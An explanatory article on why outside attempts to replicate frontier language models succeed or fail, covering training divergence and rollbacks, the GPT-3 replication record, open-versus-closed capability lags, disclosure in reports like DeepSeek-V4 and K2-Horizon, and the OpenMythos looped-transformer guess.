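# Replicating frontier AI models outside the labs that built them: why attempts fail, how a diverging training run shows itself, and what the spread of replicas means for safety

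## What counts as replicating a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Most are large language models, which write text and code, and operate other software, by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a sequence. A few companies build them and keep much of the method to themselves. Replicating one means, loosely, that someone outside the company ends up with the same model or one that does the same things. Rival firms, universities, public institutes and volunteers have all tried, usually short of both money and information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, and attributes the main gaps in evidence about the process to how little information is public.

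The word "replication" covers several quite different undertakings, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model comes about.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Its architecture is the set of layers, how they connect and what each one computes. Almost all current language models use some form of the transformer architecture. Its central operation, attention, gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter for the current prediction. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network's parameters, or weights, determine how it processes them. These are numbers, usually billions of them, that start out random and that training adjusts.

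In a mixture of experts, a layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only a fraction of them at a time. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models, the largest of which is a well-documented example. Most of its layers have 192 experts, eight of which process any given token, plus one that processes every token. The model uses about 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters per token.

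The first stage of training, pre-training, takes most of the compute. The network sees trillions of tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and other text, and at each position it must predict the next token. The loss is its prediction error. For a text of N tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The unit is the nat, from the natural logarithm, and a loss of 0.9 nats per token corresponds to a probability of about 41% for the right token, as a geometric average.

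Each training step takes a batch of text and computes the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into an adjustment. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. The learning rate therefore scales how far each step moves the parameters (Google, *Machine Learning Glossary*). Commonly used optimizers such as AdamW also keep running averages of past gradients, so the state of a run includes more than the parameters. The K2 flagship trained for 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each, or about 15 trillion tokens in total. The team saved a checkpoint, a stored state from which training can resume, roughly every 250 steps.

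Mid-training, which comes next, has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pre-training and post-training, typically shorter than the phase before it and on more specialised data. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the purpose is to strengthen particular abilities, such as mathematics, coding and handling long documents, without losing general ones. In this phase, the team trained the K2 flagship on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and increased the amount of text it could take in at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

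Post-training then shapes the model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the optimizer makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five versions of their flagship this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. They then merged the weights into one model and finished with a round of supervised fine-tuning.

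### Architecture, weights and recipe

The recipe is everything training needs besides the architecture: the data, the settings, the order of the stages and the software. An outsider can have the architecture, the recipe or the weights without having the other two.

Architecture is the easiest part of a model to borrow. For three of its smaller models, the K2 Team copied the number of layers, their width and the layout of the attention operation from Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. This saved little beyond design work, because the team still trained each network from scratch on about 22 trillion tokens of its own corpus.

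Weights are far more useful, since whoever holds them can run the model and adapt it. They normally come with the code that runs the network, which also reveals the architecture, but they come without the training recipe. Meta's Llama releases, for example, include code for running the models but none for training them, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Anyone who wants to train such a model further has to rebuild the training code, which is easy to get wrong. *Plumbline* (2026) sorts 61 problems in training code for released models into seven patterns; 32 of the problems were silent. In one of them, the training code for a model named GLM-5.3-Flash left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so training never taught the model to stop. In another, the optimizer for the same model lost its step count whenever a run resumed from a checkpoint, and training continued anyway.

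A recipe without weights is a set of instructions that someone must still pay to carry out.

This is why "open" needs a qualifier. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, usually without the data or the full recipe. A fully open model comes with weights, data, code and training logs. In his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build one of the fully open families, lists Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as open-weight models, and OLMo, Pythia, SmolLM and Marin as models that also supply data and code. He treats openness as a spectrum and places NVIDIA's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle because NVIDIA releases much of their data but not all. K2-Horizon is near the open end, with 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. But for the later stages' data, the team points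 to the pipelines that generate it, and rerunning them may well not produce the same text.

Some open-weight models have licences that set conditions on commercial use. These conditions limit what a holder may lawfully do with the model but don't affect what is technically possible.

### Five meanings of replication

| Undertaking | What the outsider copies | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
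| Exact reproduction | Released code, data and settings | Identical weights or, more loosely, a result within the normal variation between runs |
| Replication from a paper | A published description, with the gaps filled in | The loss or scores that the paper reports |
| Catching up | No particular model, only common knowledge in the field | Equal scores on the same tests, by one's own design |
| Reconstruction | A design guessed from public hints | A guess that trains and performs well; proof only if the owner later publishes |
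| Distillation | The original's outputs | A student model close to its teacher on the chosen tasks |

Exact reproduction, in the strict sense of getting the same weights bit for bit, is very hard to achieve. *TabOmics* (2026), a small model for tables of biological data rather than for language, comes with a configuration file for every stage of training, including the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's "random" choices. Rerunning it all still does not return the published weights. The original runs did not force the graphics chips to compute in a repeatable way, and most stages left one further seed unfixed, so the artificial training tables come out differently. The developers could have avoided both problems before the runs, but afterwards no one can repeat more than the procedure.

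Rounding on graphics chips can make identical training runs end differently. A computer rounds after every addition, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order in which it adds them, and a graphics chip may change that order from one run to the next. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), a study of language models with extremely coarse weights, reran one configuration with every seed fixed, and the final losses of the stable runs still differed by up to about 0.02 nats. That is a difference of roughly 2% in the probability given to the right token, which hardly matters for use. But the same rounding could determine whether some of the less stable runs stalled.

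Changing the seed can have a much larger effect. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) show four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed. All four used text with 15% random tokens mixed in. Two runs failed and two trained normally. The researchers therefore repeat each experiment with 20 seeds and report the share that fails, but nobody could afford to do this for a frontier model. An outsider who follows a complete recipe may thus get a worse run without having made a mistake.

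Replicating a model from a paper adds the outsider's own guesses to that uncertainty. Several groups tried it after OpenAI described its model GPT-3 in 2020 without releasing the weights. A copy may score lower than the paper reports because of the data, a setting the paper leaves out, a bug or bad luck, and the score alone doesn't show which. Even a matching score doesn't prove that the guesses were right.

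Catching up avoids this problem because there is no original recipe to get wrong, but the result still depends on the choice of tests. By the K2 Team's own measurements, its flagship model beats two variants of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 on a banking benchmark, and on a tool-use benchmark it beats one of them and comes close to the other. The team reports that the model's main weakness is expert-level scientific reasoning. The model has therefore caught up with those variants on some tests, which is about as much as a claim of catching up can establish. It is also a mixed case, because the design is the team's own but the arrangement of experts follows earlier work by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

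A reconstruction can't be checked against a published design. OpenMythos, for example, is a guess at the architecture of Anthropic's unpublished Claude Mythos. Such a guess might train and score well and still be a different architecture, since quite different networks can reach similar scores.

In distillation, developers collect answers from a stronger model, the teacher, and train their own model, the student, to imitate them. They don't need the teacher's weights or recipe, and the student can have any architecture. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to fine-tune a highly capable one, though fine-tuning starts from a model that somebody has already pre-trained. They add that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because it requires an existing teacher, but that it can speed the spread of advanced abilities, including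 those of closed models.

### Two senses of divergence

"Divergence" has two unrelated meanings in this field. Behavioural divergence means that a finished copy behaves differently from its original, for example by refusing fewer harmful requests or being less honest. It can occur even when the two models' loss and usual scores agree. The loss is an average over ordinary text, very little of which consists of dangerous requests.

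Training divergence happens earlier, during the run. The loss normally falls, quickly at first and then slowly, but sometimes it jumps. If it soon comes back down by itself, engineers call this a loss spike. The run has diverged if the loss keeps rising or stays high until somebody intervenes.

The line between a spike and a divergence is a convention. Zhang and colleagues count a run as diverged when its loss stays more than 0.5 nats per token above its lowest earlier value for at least 600 steps in a row. A rise of 0.5 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the right token has dropped to about 61% of what it was. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), a small fine-tuning study, instead counts any loss on held-out text above 1.5 times the best earlier value, after step 500. In the run that prompted this rule, the loss rose from 1.46 to 6.99 within 100 steps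 and then recovered, so it would be a spike under the definition above. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the rule after seeing the run's test scores.

On a large run, the team steps in before 600 steps have passed. During the pre-training of the K2 flagship, the loss once climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and was still above its normal level some 430 steps later, when the team abandoned that branch and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. The loss did not rise that way when the team ran the same steps again. This is called a rollback, and it is the standard response, together with fixes such as lowering the learning rate or skipping the batches of text around the jump.

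A run counts as out of control, or unrecoverable, when rollbacks and the standard fixes no longer stop the loss from rising again. A single jump, however large, is poor evidence of that. Near step 199,555, the loss of the K2 flagship rose to about 18, higher than the 12.4 or so that blind guessing among its 250,624 possible tokens would give. The spike repeatedly returned at almost the same step when the run resumed from the nearest checkpoint, until the team went back 3,500 steps. The problem then reappeared a little later, and the run resumed more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500 without getting past it. Rolling back just 500 steps further, to step 200,000, got training through that stretch.

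## How often attempts succeed, and how long they take

The K2 flagship recovered from its unstable stretch of training and was released. Nobody knows precisely how typical that is, because the best evidence on rebuilding a particular frontier model concerns only GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from May 2020. The blog post *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023) counts every public copy as a failure. Ben Cottier, who studied many of the same models for the think tank Rethink Priorities, counts one success. The two counts differ mostly because they use different standards for success.

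### The GPT-3 record

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, covers GPT-3 and eight models that resemble it. He did most of the research between April and August 2022, using public sources and exchanges with about 30 experts. For each model he recorded or estimated the date, the training compute, the cost, the size of the core team and how the model compared with GPT-3. Seven of the nine met his definition of "GPT-3-like": the model predicts the next token, uses all its parameters for every token, and took at least 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. The other two were clearly weaker, but he thought they were worth studying for other reasons.

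Seven months after GPT-3's publication, DeepMind, then Google's sister company, had produced a better model, Gopher. Gopher was DeepMind's own model, so it is a case of catching up rather than replication, as the previous section uses those terms. Replicating GPT-3 took 23 months, until Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022. Cottier counted a model as a replica only if it had the same architecture as the original, was trained from random weights, and scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.

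An outsider relying on publications would have measured a lag of 19 months rather than seven, because DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but did not publish the paper until December 2021. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held the paper back for nine months and that OpenAI had delayed its own GPT-3 paper by four. Such delays can distort any lag that outsiders calculate from release dates.

OPT-175B only just passed Cottier's test. Its accuracy was about 2% below GPT-3's on average over 14 benchmarks, and Cottier calls the 2% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". He chose it partly because Meta had described the two models as comparable. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall, but he left the rest of the study as it was.

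Meta's own results are mixed too. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) built OPT to "roughly match" GPT-3 and tested it on 16 standard language tasks. It did about as well as GPT-3 on ten and worse on three. Results on the other three were too erratic to interpret, probably because the test sets were small. These comparisons were zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contained no worked examples. With examples in the prompt, OPT's average fell behind GPT-3's.

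*Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* sets a stricter standard, under which an attempt fails if a model of similar or larger size does not match the performance reported in the original GPT-3 paper. OPT-175B fails because it matches GPT-3 on some tasks but not across the wider range on which OpenAI had tested GPT-3. The post also cites how much better OpenAI's models at the time were in everyday use. That comparison is less fair because OpenAI had by then trained its models further to follow instructions, although the post notes that similarly tuned versions of OPT also did worse.

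Cottier knew of only one other project that had explicitly set out to copy GPT-3. Either one of the two attempts succeeded or neither did, depending on the standard for success. This fits the claim that most attempts fail, but two cases are too few to establish a rate.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

The other project was GPT-NeoX, by EleutherAI, an independent research collective. Sid Black, its largest contributor, told Cottier that replicating GPT-3 had been the group's founding goal. The group began with free access to Google's AI chips (TPUs). According to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, the group concluded that these would not be enough to train a model like GPT-3 in under two years. Then CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, approached the group and later supplied graphics chips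 for free.

The new hardware was still small for the purpose. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, report training on 96 NVIDIA A100 chips at about 117 trillion operations per second each. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so at that speed a full-size copy would have needed

$$\frac{3.1\times10^{23}}{96 \times 1.17\times10^{14}} \approx 2.8\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or more than ten months without a single interruption. Meta had 992 chips of the same generation, each with twice the memory, and could have done the same arithmetic in about 25 days at its best reported speed. The 20-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI trained instead needed roughly two months of computing on its 96 chips, by the same kind of estimate.

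GPT-NeoX-20B met its stated goal but fell well short as a copy of GPT-3, with about a ninth of the parameters and significantly lower scores. Black and colleagues say they aimed to make a powerful model publicly accessible. They released the weights, the training code and a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps, and they describe the model as, to their knowledge, the largest of its type with public weights at the time.

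A tight compute budget also limits a team's ability to tune settings and correct mistakes. Black and colleagues did not have the compute to search for good settings at full size, so they took most of them from the GPT-3 paper and interpolated the learning rate between two of OpenAI's model sizes. A coding oversight also gave each layer two separate normalisation steps where the design called for a shared one, and the team noticed only after training had gone too far to restart. Later experiments on small models showed no effect on performance, but the team had money for only one run, so it would have had to keep the mistake even if it had done harm.

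### What held the copies back

Cottier ranked compute as the main obstacle, followed by expertise in training large models. Data and ideas mattered much less, because collecting the raw text cost far less than the compute and most of the ideas were public.

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
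| All compute, including trials and failed runs | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The ranges in brackets are his 90% confidence intervals. After two years, the final run was about seven times cheaper, largely because chips had improved. Total compute still cost three to four times as much as the final run, so a budget for that run alone will run out early. These costs are for a model that is now many generations old.

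Money can partly replace skill. Cottier estimates that copying GPT-3 on a total compute budget of about $2 million would have taken the people and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. With about $10 million, four people with two years of combined experience could have done it, because they could afford to waste more. He calls the model rough, and its intervals are wide.

Publicity about what GPT-3 could do, donated compute, and free software for training large models sped up the followers. According to Cottier, the lack of such software delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data, but it took GPT-3 to convince them that a very large language model would be worth the money.

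*Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* puts more weight on data. OpenAI had used a classifier to filter out low-quality web text, but neither Meta nor the group behind BLOOM, another open model of GPT-3's size, did the same. The OPT corpus also still contained many duplicates. The post compares published papers and has no experiment that changes one factor at a time, so it suggests these causes but doesn't establish them. However, Black and colleagues independently call the training data "almost certainly the biggest known unknown factor" in comparisons with GPT-3.

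I don't think the two accounts conflict, because compute largely determines whether a group can finish a model of the right size, while data matters more for how well the finished model scores.

### The lag today

Most recent measurements track how long open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models have already reached, rather than how often replication attempts succeed or how long they take. Three of them, each using a different method, put the lag at between two and six months.

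Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites Epoch's finding that the gap between the best open and closed models averages eight points, or about four months. On 1 September 2026 the gap was five points.

Mozilla's own estimate, about 4.4 months, uses data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can handle. METR expresses this as a time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to the horizons of open and closed models and measured the distance between them. The closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months on this fit, so a delay of 4.4 months corresponds to a ratio of

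$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74.$$

When the best closed model can handle twelve-hour tasks, the best open one would manage tasks of about seven hours. In the same fit, the task length open models can handle also doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in under a year. That is a good reason not to extrapolate from the fit, which Mozilla itself calls a simplified computation. The different growth rates also mean that the estimated lag depends on the date chosen to measure it.

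In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures each model's lag directly, without fitting a trend. He counts the days from when a closed model with an equal or higher score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index first became publicly available to when the open model's weights were released. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was released on 1 December, 175 days behind Claude Fable 5. Among older releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and DeepSeek-R1 130.

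An open model's lag is shortest at release and grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. An average over time, such as Epoch's, will therefore usually be higher than the release-day figure for the best open model. The choice of model matters as much. Ergo's lag is nearly three times Kimi's, by the same method and in the same season. The lag for a given score can be measured only once an open model reaches that score. On 3 December the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 against Kimi's 337, so the lag for a score of 368 was not yet known.

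The largest gap in these measurements is that they omit unreleased models. A company may have a model with a given score months before the public does, as Raschka points out and as happened with DeepMind's Gopher. Open developers also finish their models before they release the weights, so only the difference between the two delays biases the measured lag. If closed companies hold their best models back for longer, the true lag is longer than the published one.

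A single index also averages gaps between open and closed models that vary widely by skill. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of professional knowledge work, Kimi K3 was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, so by the usual formula graders would prefer the closed model's work about 63% of the time. On a test of retrieving several facts from a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. Most of these results come from the models' developers. The lag on any one skill, such as cyberattack, may differ from the overall figure.

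### Why catching up is faster than copying

The only arguably successful replication took two years, but developers now trail closed models by only a few months. Matching a model's performance was already faster than replicating the model in 2020–2022. DeepMind beat GPT-3 within seven months using its own design, and Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models from before OPT-175B whose developers had improved on existing methods with no apparent intention of copying GPT-3. He was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this class came from a company with AI research among its main activities and more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with one. The firms behind today's short lags are of the same kind. How much of their speed comes from training on the closed models' outputs is disputed.

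Catching up is also easier in one respect, because the developer can use whatever has become cheaper or better since the original. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers published new scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's loss to its size and the amount of training text. These implied that GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Cottier estimates that a smaller model trained on more text could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute, while a faithful copy would have needed the full amount. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter multilingual model, was in the middle of training when the new laws came out. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the developers responded by training their large models on an additional 25 billion tokens, for which they had to reuse text.

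GPT-3 was a good target for copying because OpenAI had published its architecture and settings. If a closed model's architecture is secret, outsiders can't check whether a copy meets Cottier's definition. Access to open-weight models that match the closed model would not provide all the missing information. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

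Given the short lags, a rich and experienced developer can probably reach today's scores within months. The lags are only weak evidence that a small group could do the same, or that anyone could rebuild a particular model.

### The missing failures

No census of replication attempts appears to exist. Cottier's list is the closest thing to one, but it covers only attempts to replicate GPT-3 over about two years, and it is incomplete. When Cottier asked Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, about other attempts, Leahy named two that Cottier had not come across, a Russian model with 13 billion parameters and a Japanese one with 6.8 billion. Neither came close to GPT-3. Cottier was looking for failures and still missed these, so there are probably other attempts that never led to a public release.

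Teams have good reasons to publish a success and few to write up a failure, and this can distort the record badly. Suppose a share s of attempts succeed, that teams make successes public with probability a, and that they make failures public with probability b. The share of successes among the attempts that anyone hears about is then

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a+(1-s)\,b}.$$

If 20% of attempts succeeded (s), and 90% of successes (a) but only 10% of failures (b) were made public, 69% of the attempts on the public record would be successes. These values are invented but not absurd. Nobody knows the real values of a and b, so nobody can work out the true success rate from the public record.

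Successes can also go unreported, which biases the count in the other direction. A company that matches a rival's model in-house has no need to announce it, and neither does an intelligence agency. Cottier limits his claims to publicly known models. Some attempts also stop being presented as replications, because a team that falls short of its target can release what it has as a model in its own right, and may be sincere in doing so.

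Lag measurements have the same problem in a milder form. They cover only major models that were released, so they describe the pace of the developers who finished.

### Five ways to fail

| Failure | Where the attempt stops | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Never funded | Before training, for lack of chips or money | Usually nothing |
| Scaled down | At a model much smaller than the original | A release under its own name |
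| Unverifiable guess | At a design that nobody can compare with the original | Code or a model, but no verdict |
| Unstable run | During training, when the loss no longer recovers | Little, unless the team publishes its logs |
| Score shortfall | After training, when the model scores below the original | A paper, and often the weights |

Lack of funding is probably the most common reason for failure, given how strongly compute dominates Cottier's ranking, but it is the least visible. EleutherAI would have failed this way if CoreWeave had not donated chips, and with them it became the clearest case of scaling down. OpenMythos will remain an unverifiable guess unless Anthropic publishes the design of Claude Mythos.

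Public accounts of training runs often mention instability but rarely record it as the reason a run was abandoned. Zhang, Roller and colleagues saw the loss diverge repeatedly while training OPT-175B, and each time they restarted the run, typically from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. The BLOOM team met instability in trials at 104 billion parameters. It tried different optimizer settings, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and limits on the size of the gradient, but *BLOOM* reports that none of these helped. The team still completed the 176-billion-parameter model. Teams that lost a run for good would have had much less to publish, so the scarcity of reported cases is only weak evidence that such failures are rare.

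An unstable training run can also leave the finished model with lower scores. *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* suggests that Meta's repeated changes to the settings during training are one reason OPT-175B ended up weaker than GPT-3, though nobody has tested this by training a second OPT-175B without those changes. Some of the shortfall may also come from the tests. OPT scored consistently below GPT-3's published results on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension benchmark, but when Zhang, Roller and colleagues ran OpenAI's own model through their test set-up, it could not reach those results either.

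## Working out the design: what is published and what must be guessed

The teams that copied GPT-3 had OpenAI's paper, which gave the architecture and the main settings. Anyone rebuilding a leading model of 2026 may start with far less or far more, because some developers disclose nothing and others release almost every file. Four levels of disclosure cover most cases.

| What the developer discloses | Example | What a replicator can do | What a replicator must guess |
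|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the design | Claude Mythos | Study the answers and build a model from scratch | Architecture, data and the rest of the recipe |
| Weights and a technical report | DeepSeek-V4 | Run and adapt the model, copy its architecture and most settings | The data and parts of the schedule |
| Weights, a report and some of the data | NVIDIA's Nemotron | Also train on the released data | The missing data |
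| Nearly everything | K2-Horizon | Also rerun stages and compare the results with the logs | Little about pre-training, more about the later stages |

### What a closed model gives away

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Its intended readers are scientists who use such systems in experiments, but the problems it describes also affect people trying to replicate a model.

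The hidden procedure may involve much more than a language model. Providers add their own instructions to each request, filter the answers, and may connect the model to a search engine or a calculator. A system with a calculator does better at arithmetic than its language model does alone. A replicator who didn't know about the calculator might spend months trying to match the system's arithmetic by improving the training data.

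The model being copied can also change without notice. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's results each changed between their March and June 2023 versions, by up to 60%. Providers eventually withdraw old versions, and then nobody can compare a copy with its original.

Text answers also reveal very little about the network behind them, such as its number of layers, let alone its training data. Someone with the weights can see the probability that the model gives to every possible next token, but a fully closed system returns only the generated text, which is enough to measure how well the model does a task.

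### What DeepSeek published about V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on two models whose weights anyone can download. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 61 layers. Each layer has 384 experts, six of which process any given token, plus one that processes every token. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. The report also gives the width of the layers, the number of attention heads and the degree to which each attention layer compresses earlier text. A replicator could get most of these details from the weights and the accompanying code without the report.

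The training settings are more valuable, because the weights don't show how the developer trained the model. DeepSeek used an optimizer called Muon for most of the parameters and AdamW for the rest, and the report gives the settings for both. For the smaller model, V4-Flash, the learning rate rises over the first 2,000 steps, stays at 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for most of the run, then falls to a tenth of that. Training sequences start at about 4,000 tokens and lengthen to 16,000, then 64,000, then a million. The report also describes two fixes for unstable training.

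Some of the missing details would be expensive to guess. The learning rate starts to fall "near the end" of a run of 32 trillion tokens, which could mean the last 5% (1.6 trillion tokens) or the last 20% (6.4 trillion). The batch size grows from an unspecified "small size" to 75.5 million tokens. V4-Flash trains on its first trillion tokens with ordinary attention, then switches to sparse attention, which takes less compute. V4-Pro uses ordinary attention for "a longer stage" of unstated length. Where the report omits a design detail altogether, the settings of the earlier DeepSeek-V3 apply, so a replicator also needs that model's report.

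The data section is much vaguer. DeepSeek trained on more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". It removed mass-produced and templated web pages and favoured scientific papers and technical reports among the long documents. DeepSeek does not name the datasets or give their proportions. A replicator could therefore build the same network and train it with nearly the same settings, but would have to assemble their own training text.

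Whether weights and a report are enough depends on the purpose. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are enough to evaluate a model and compare it with others. Explaining how the model's inner workings produce its behaviour may also require the training data or code. Replicators usually need this explanation because they have to know which parts of the recipe produced the ability they want to copy.

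### How far recent releases fill the gap

None of the sixteen prominent releases in Mozilla's August 2026 analysis came with the data recipe, and these are the models most people would want to copy. Some other open models do come with it. Mozilla mentions one in its introduction, a national model for which a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code.

Partial data releases help more than this count suggests. For *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team drew about 7.5 trillion tokens of its pool of source text from public NVIDIA datasets. But a list of sources doesn't show how much of each to use. The team considered three mixtures of the same sources, in which the share of web text ranged from 23% to 37% and that of instruction-style text from 4% to 13%.

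K2-Horizon came out after Mozilla's analysis and leaves much less to guess about pre-training. Besides the checkpoints, data, logs and code, the team published a report that gives the batch size, number of steps, peak learning rate, warm-up and weight decay for every model, and the share of each category of text in the final mixtures.

The logs show what a normal run looks like, which no list of settings can do. The flagship's loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the first phase of pre-training and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second. The rise came after the K2 Team changed the data mixture, discarded the optimizer's running averages and restarted the learning rate from near zero. A replicator who saw the same rise and didn't have the logs could easily mistake it for the start of a failure.

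Even this release has gaps. The team doesn't redistribute the public datasets or the multilingual text, which covers 17 languages, so a replicator has to collect them from their original publishers. The programs that generate the data for the later stages relied on other companies' models and on about five million requests to a web search service, and the search results will have changed by the time anyone repeats the requests. K2-Horizon describes pre-training almost completely, but for the later stages it provides a method for producing the data rather than the exact data used.

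### OpenMythos, a guess published as code

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is at the other extreme. The programmer Kye Gomez published OpenMythos, a code implementation of his guess at its architecture. It includes configurations from one billion to one trillion parameters but no trained weights. He describes it as a theoretical reconstruction based on public research and speculation, and says it has no connection to Anthropic.

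Gomez guesses that the design is a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer passes each token once through dozens of different layers. OpenMythos runs a few ordinary layers once at the start and a few once at the end. Between them, a single layer runs many times, each time on its own previous output. This lets the model do more computation without more parameters.

The idea is plausible. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Their 770-million-parameter model scored 25.1 on a standard collection of benchmarks, against 25.5 for an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. A company serving a very large model would welcome needing fewer parameters, but that isn't evidence that Anthropic made the same choice.

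In April 2026 a hobbyist tried the one-billion-parameter version on a home computer. Without trained weights, the model could not produce sensible text, but the hobbyist could still check whether the loops changed its output. They did, and the output settled as the loops continued. The model's most likely next token matched its choice after sixteen loops at 35% of positions after one loop, 73% after three and 96% after twelve.

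The test also showed that an OpenMythos model configured for sixteen loops crashes on the seventeenth, because the code stores a small adjustment for each loop in a table. The project's description does not mention this limit, which removes one attraction of a looped model, that a user could run extra loops on a hard problem. The loss may be small, since Prairie and colleagues found that the benefit of extra loops levels off near the average number used in training.

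In the test, the code matched published research on looped transformers. This is not evidence about Claude Mythos, because no outsider can compare the code with Anthropic's design.

### How one missing constraint stops training

The home test is more informative about a different risk, which is that a copy can have the right layers in the right order and still fail because of one missing line. Looped transformers are prone to this because any error in scale repeats with every loop. Prairie and colleagues write each loop as

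$$h_{t+1} = a\,h_t + b\,e + R(h_t, e),$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state (the numbers the network is working on) after $t$ loops, $e$ is the encoded input, which enters again on every loop, and $R$ is what the transformer layers add. In the real model $a$ and $b$ are matrices, but the argument is easier to follow with single numbers. The growth factor $a$ determines how much of the old state carries over. If we ignore $R$ and start near zero, the size of the state after $T$ loops is

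$$s\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{T-1}),$$

where $s$ is its size after the first loop. For $a$ between 0 and 1, the sum approaches $1/(1-a)$ and the state settles. When $a$ is 1, the state grows by the same amount each time, and above 1 it grows exponentially.

The hobbyist set the growth factor by hand and measured the state after each loop:

| Loops completed | Growth factor 0.37 | Growth factor 1.0 | Growth factor 2.0 |
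|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 91 | 92 |
| 4 | 141 | 363 | 1,367 |
| 8 | 144 | 726 | 23,232 |

With $s$ at 91, the formula gives 144, 728 and about 23,200 after eight loops. The close match shows that the code implements the formula correctly. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because any number that doubles on every loop becomes large.

During training, the optimizer is free to change the growth factor, and nothing in the basic design keeps it below 1. Prairie and colleagues prevent the problem by choosing a formula that cannot produce a larger value. In OpenMythos it takes the form

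$$a = \exp(-e^{x}).$$

The optimizer can set $x$ to any value, but $e^x$ is always positive, so $a$ always lies between 0 and 1. At the starting value of $x = 0$, the formula gives 0.368, and the hobbyist measured the same value in the code. A diagram of the architecture would not show this constraint.

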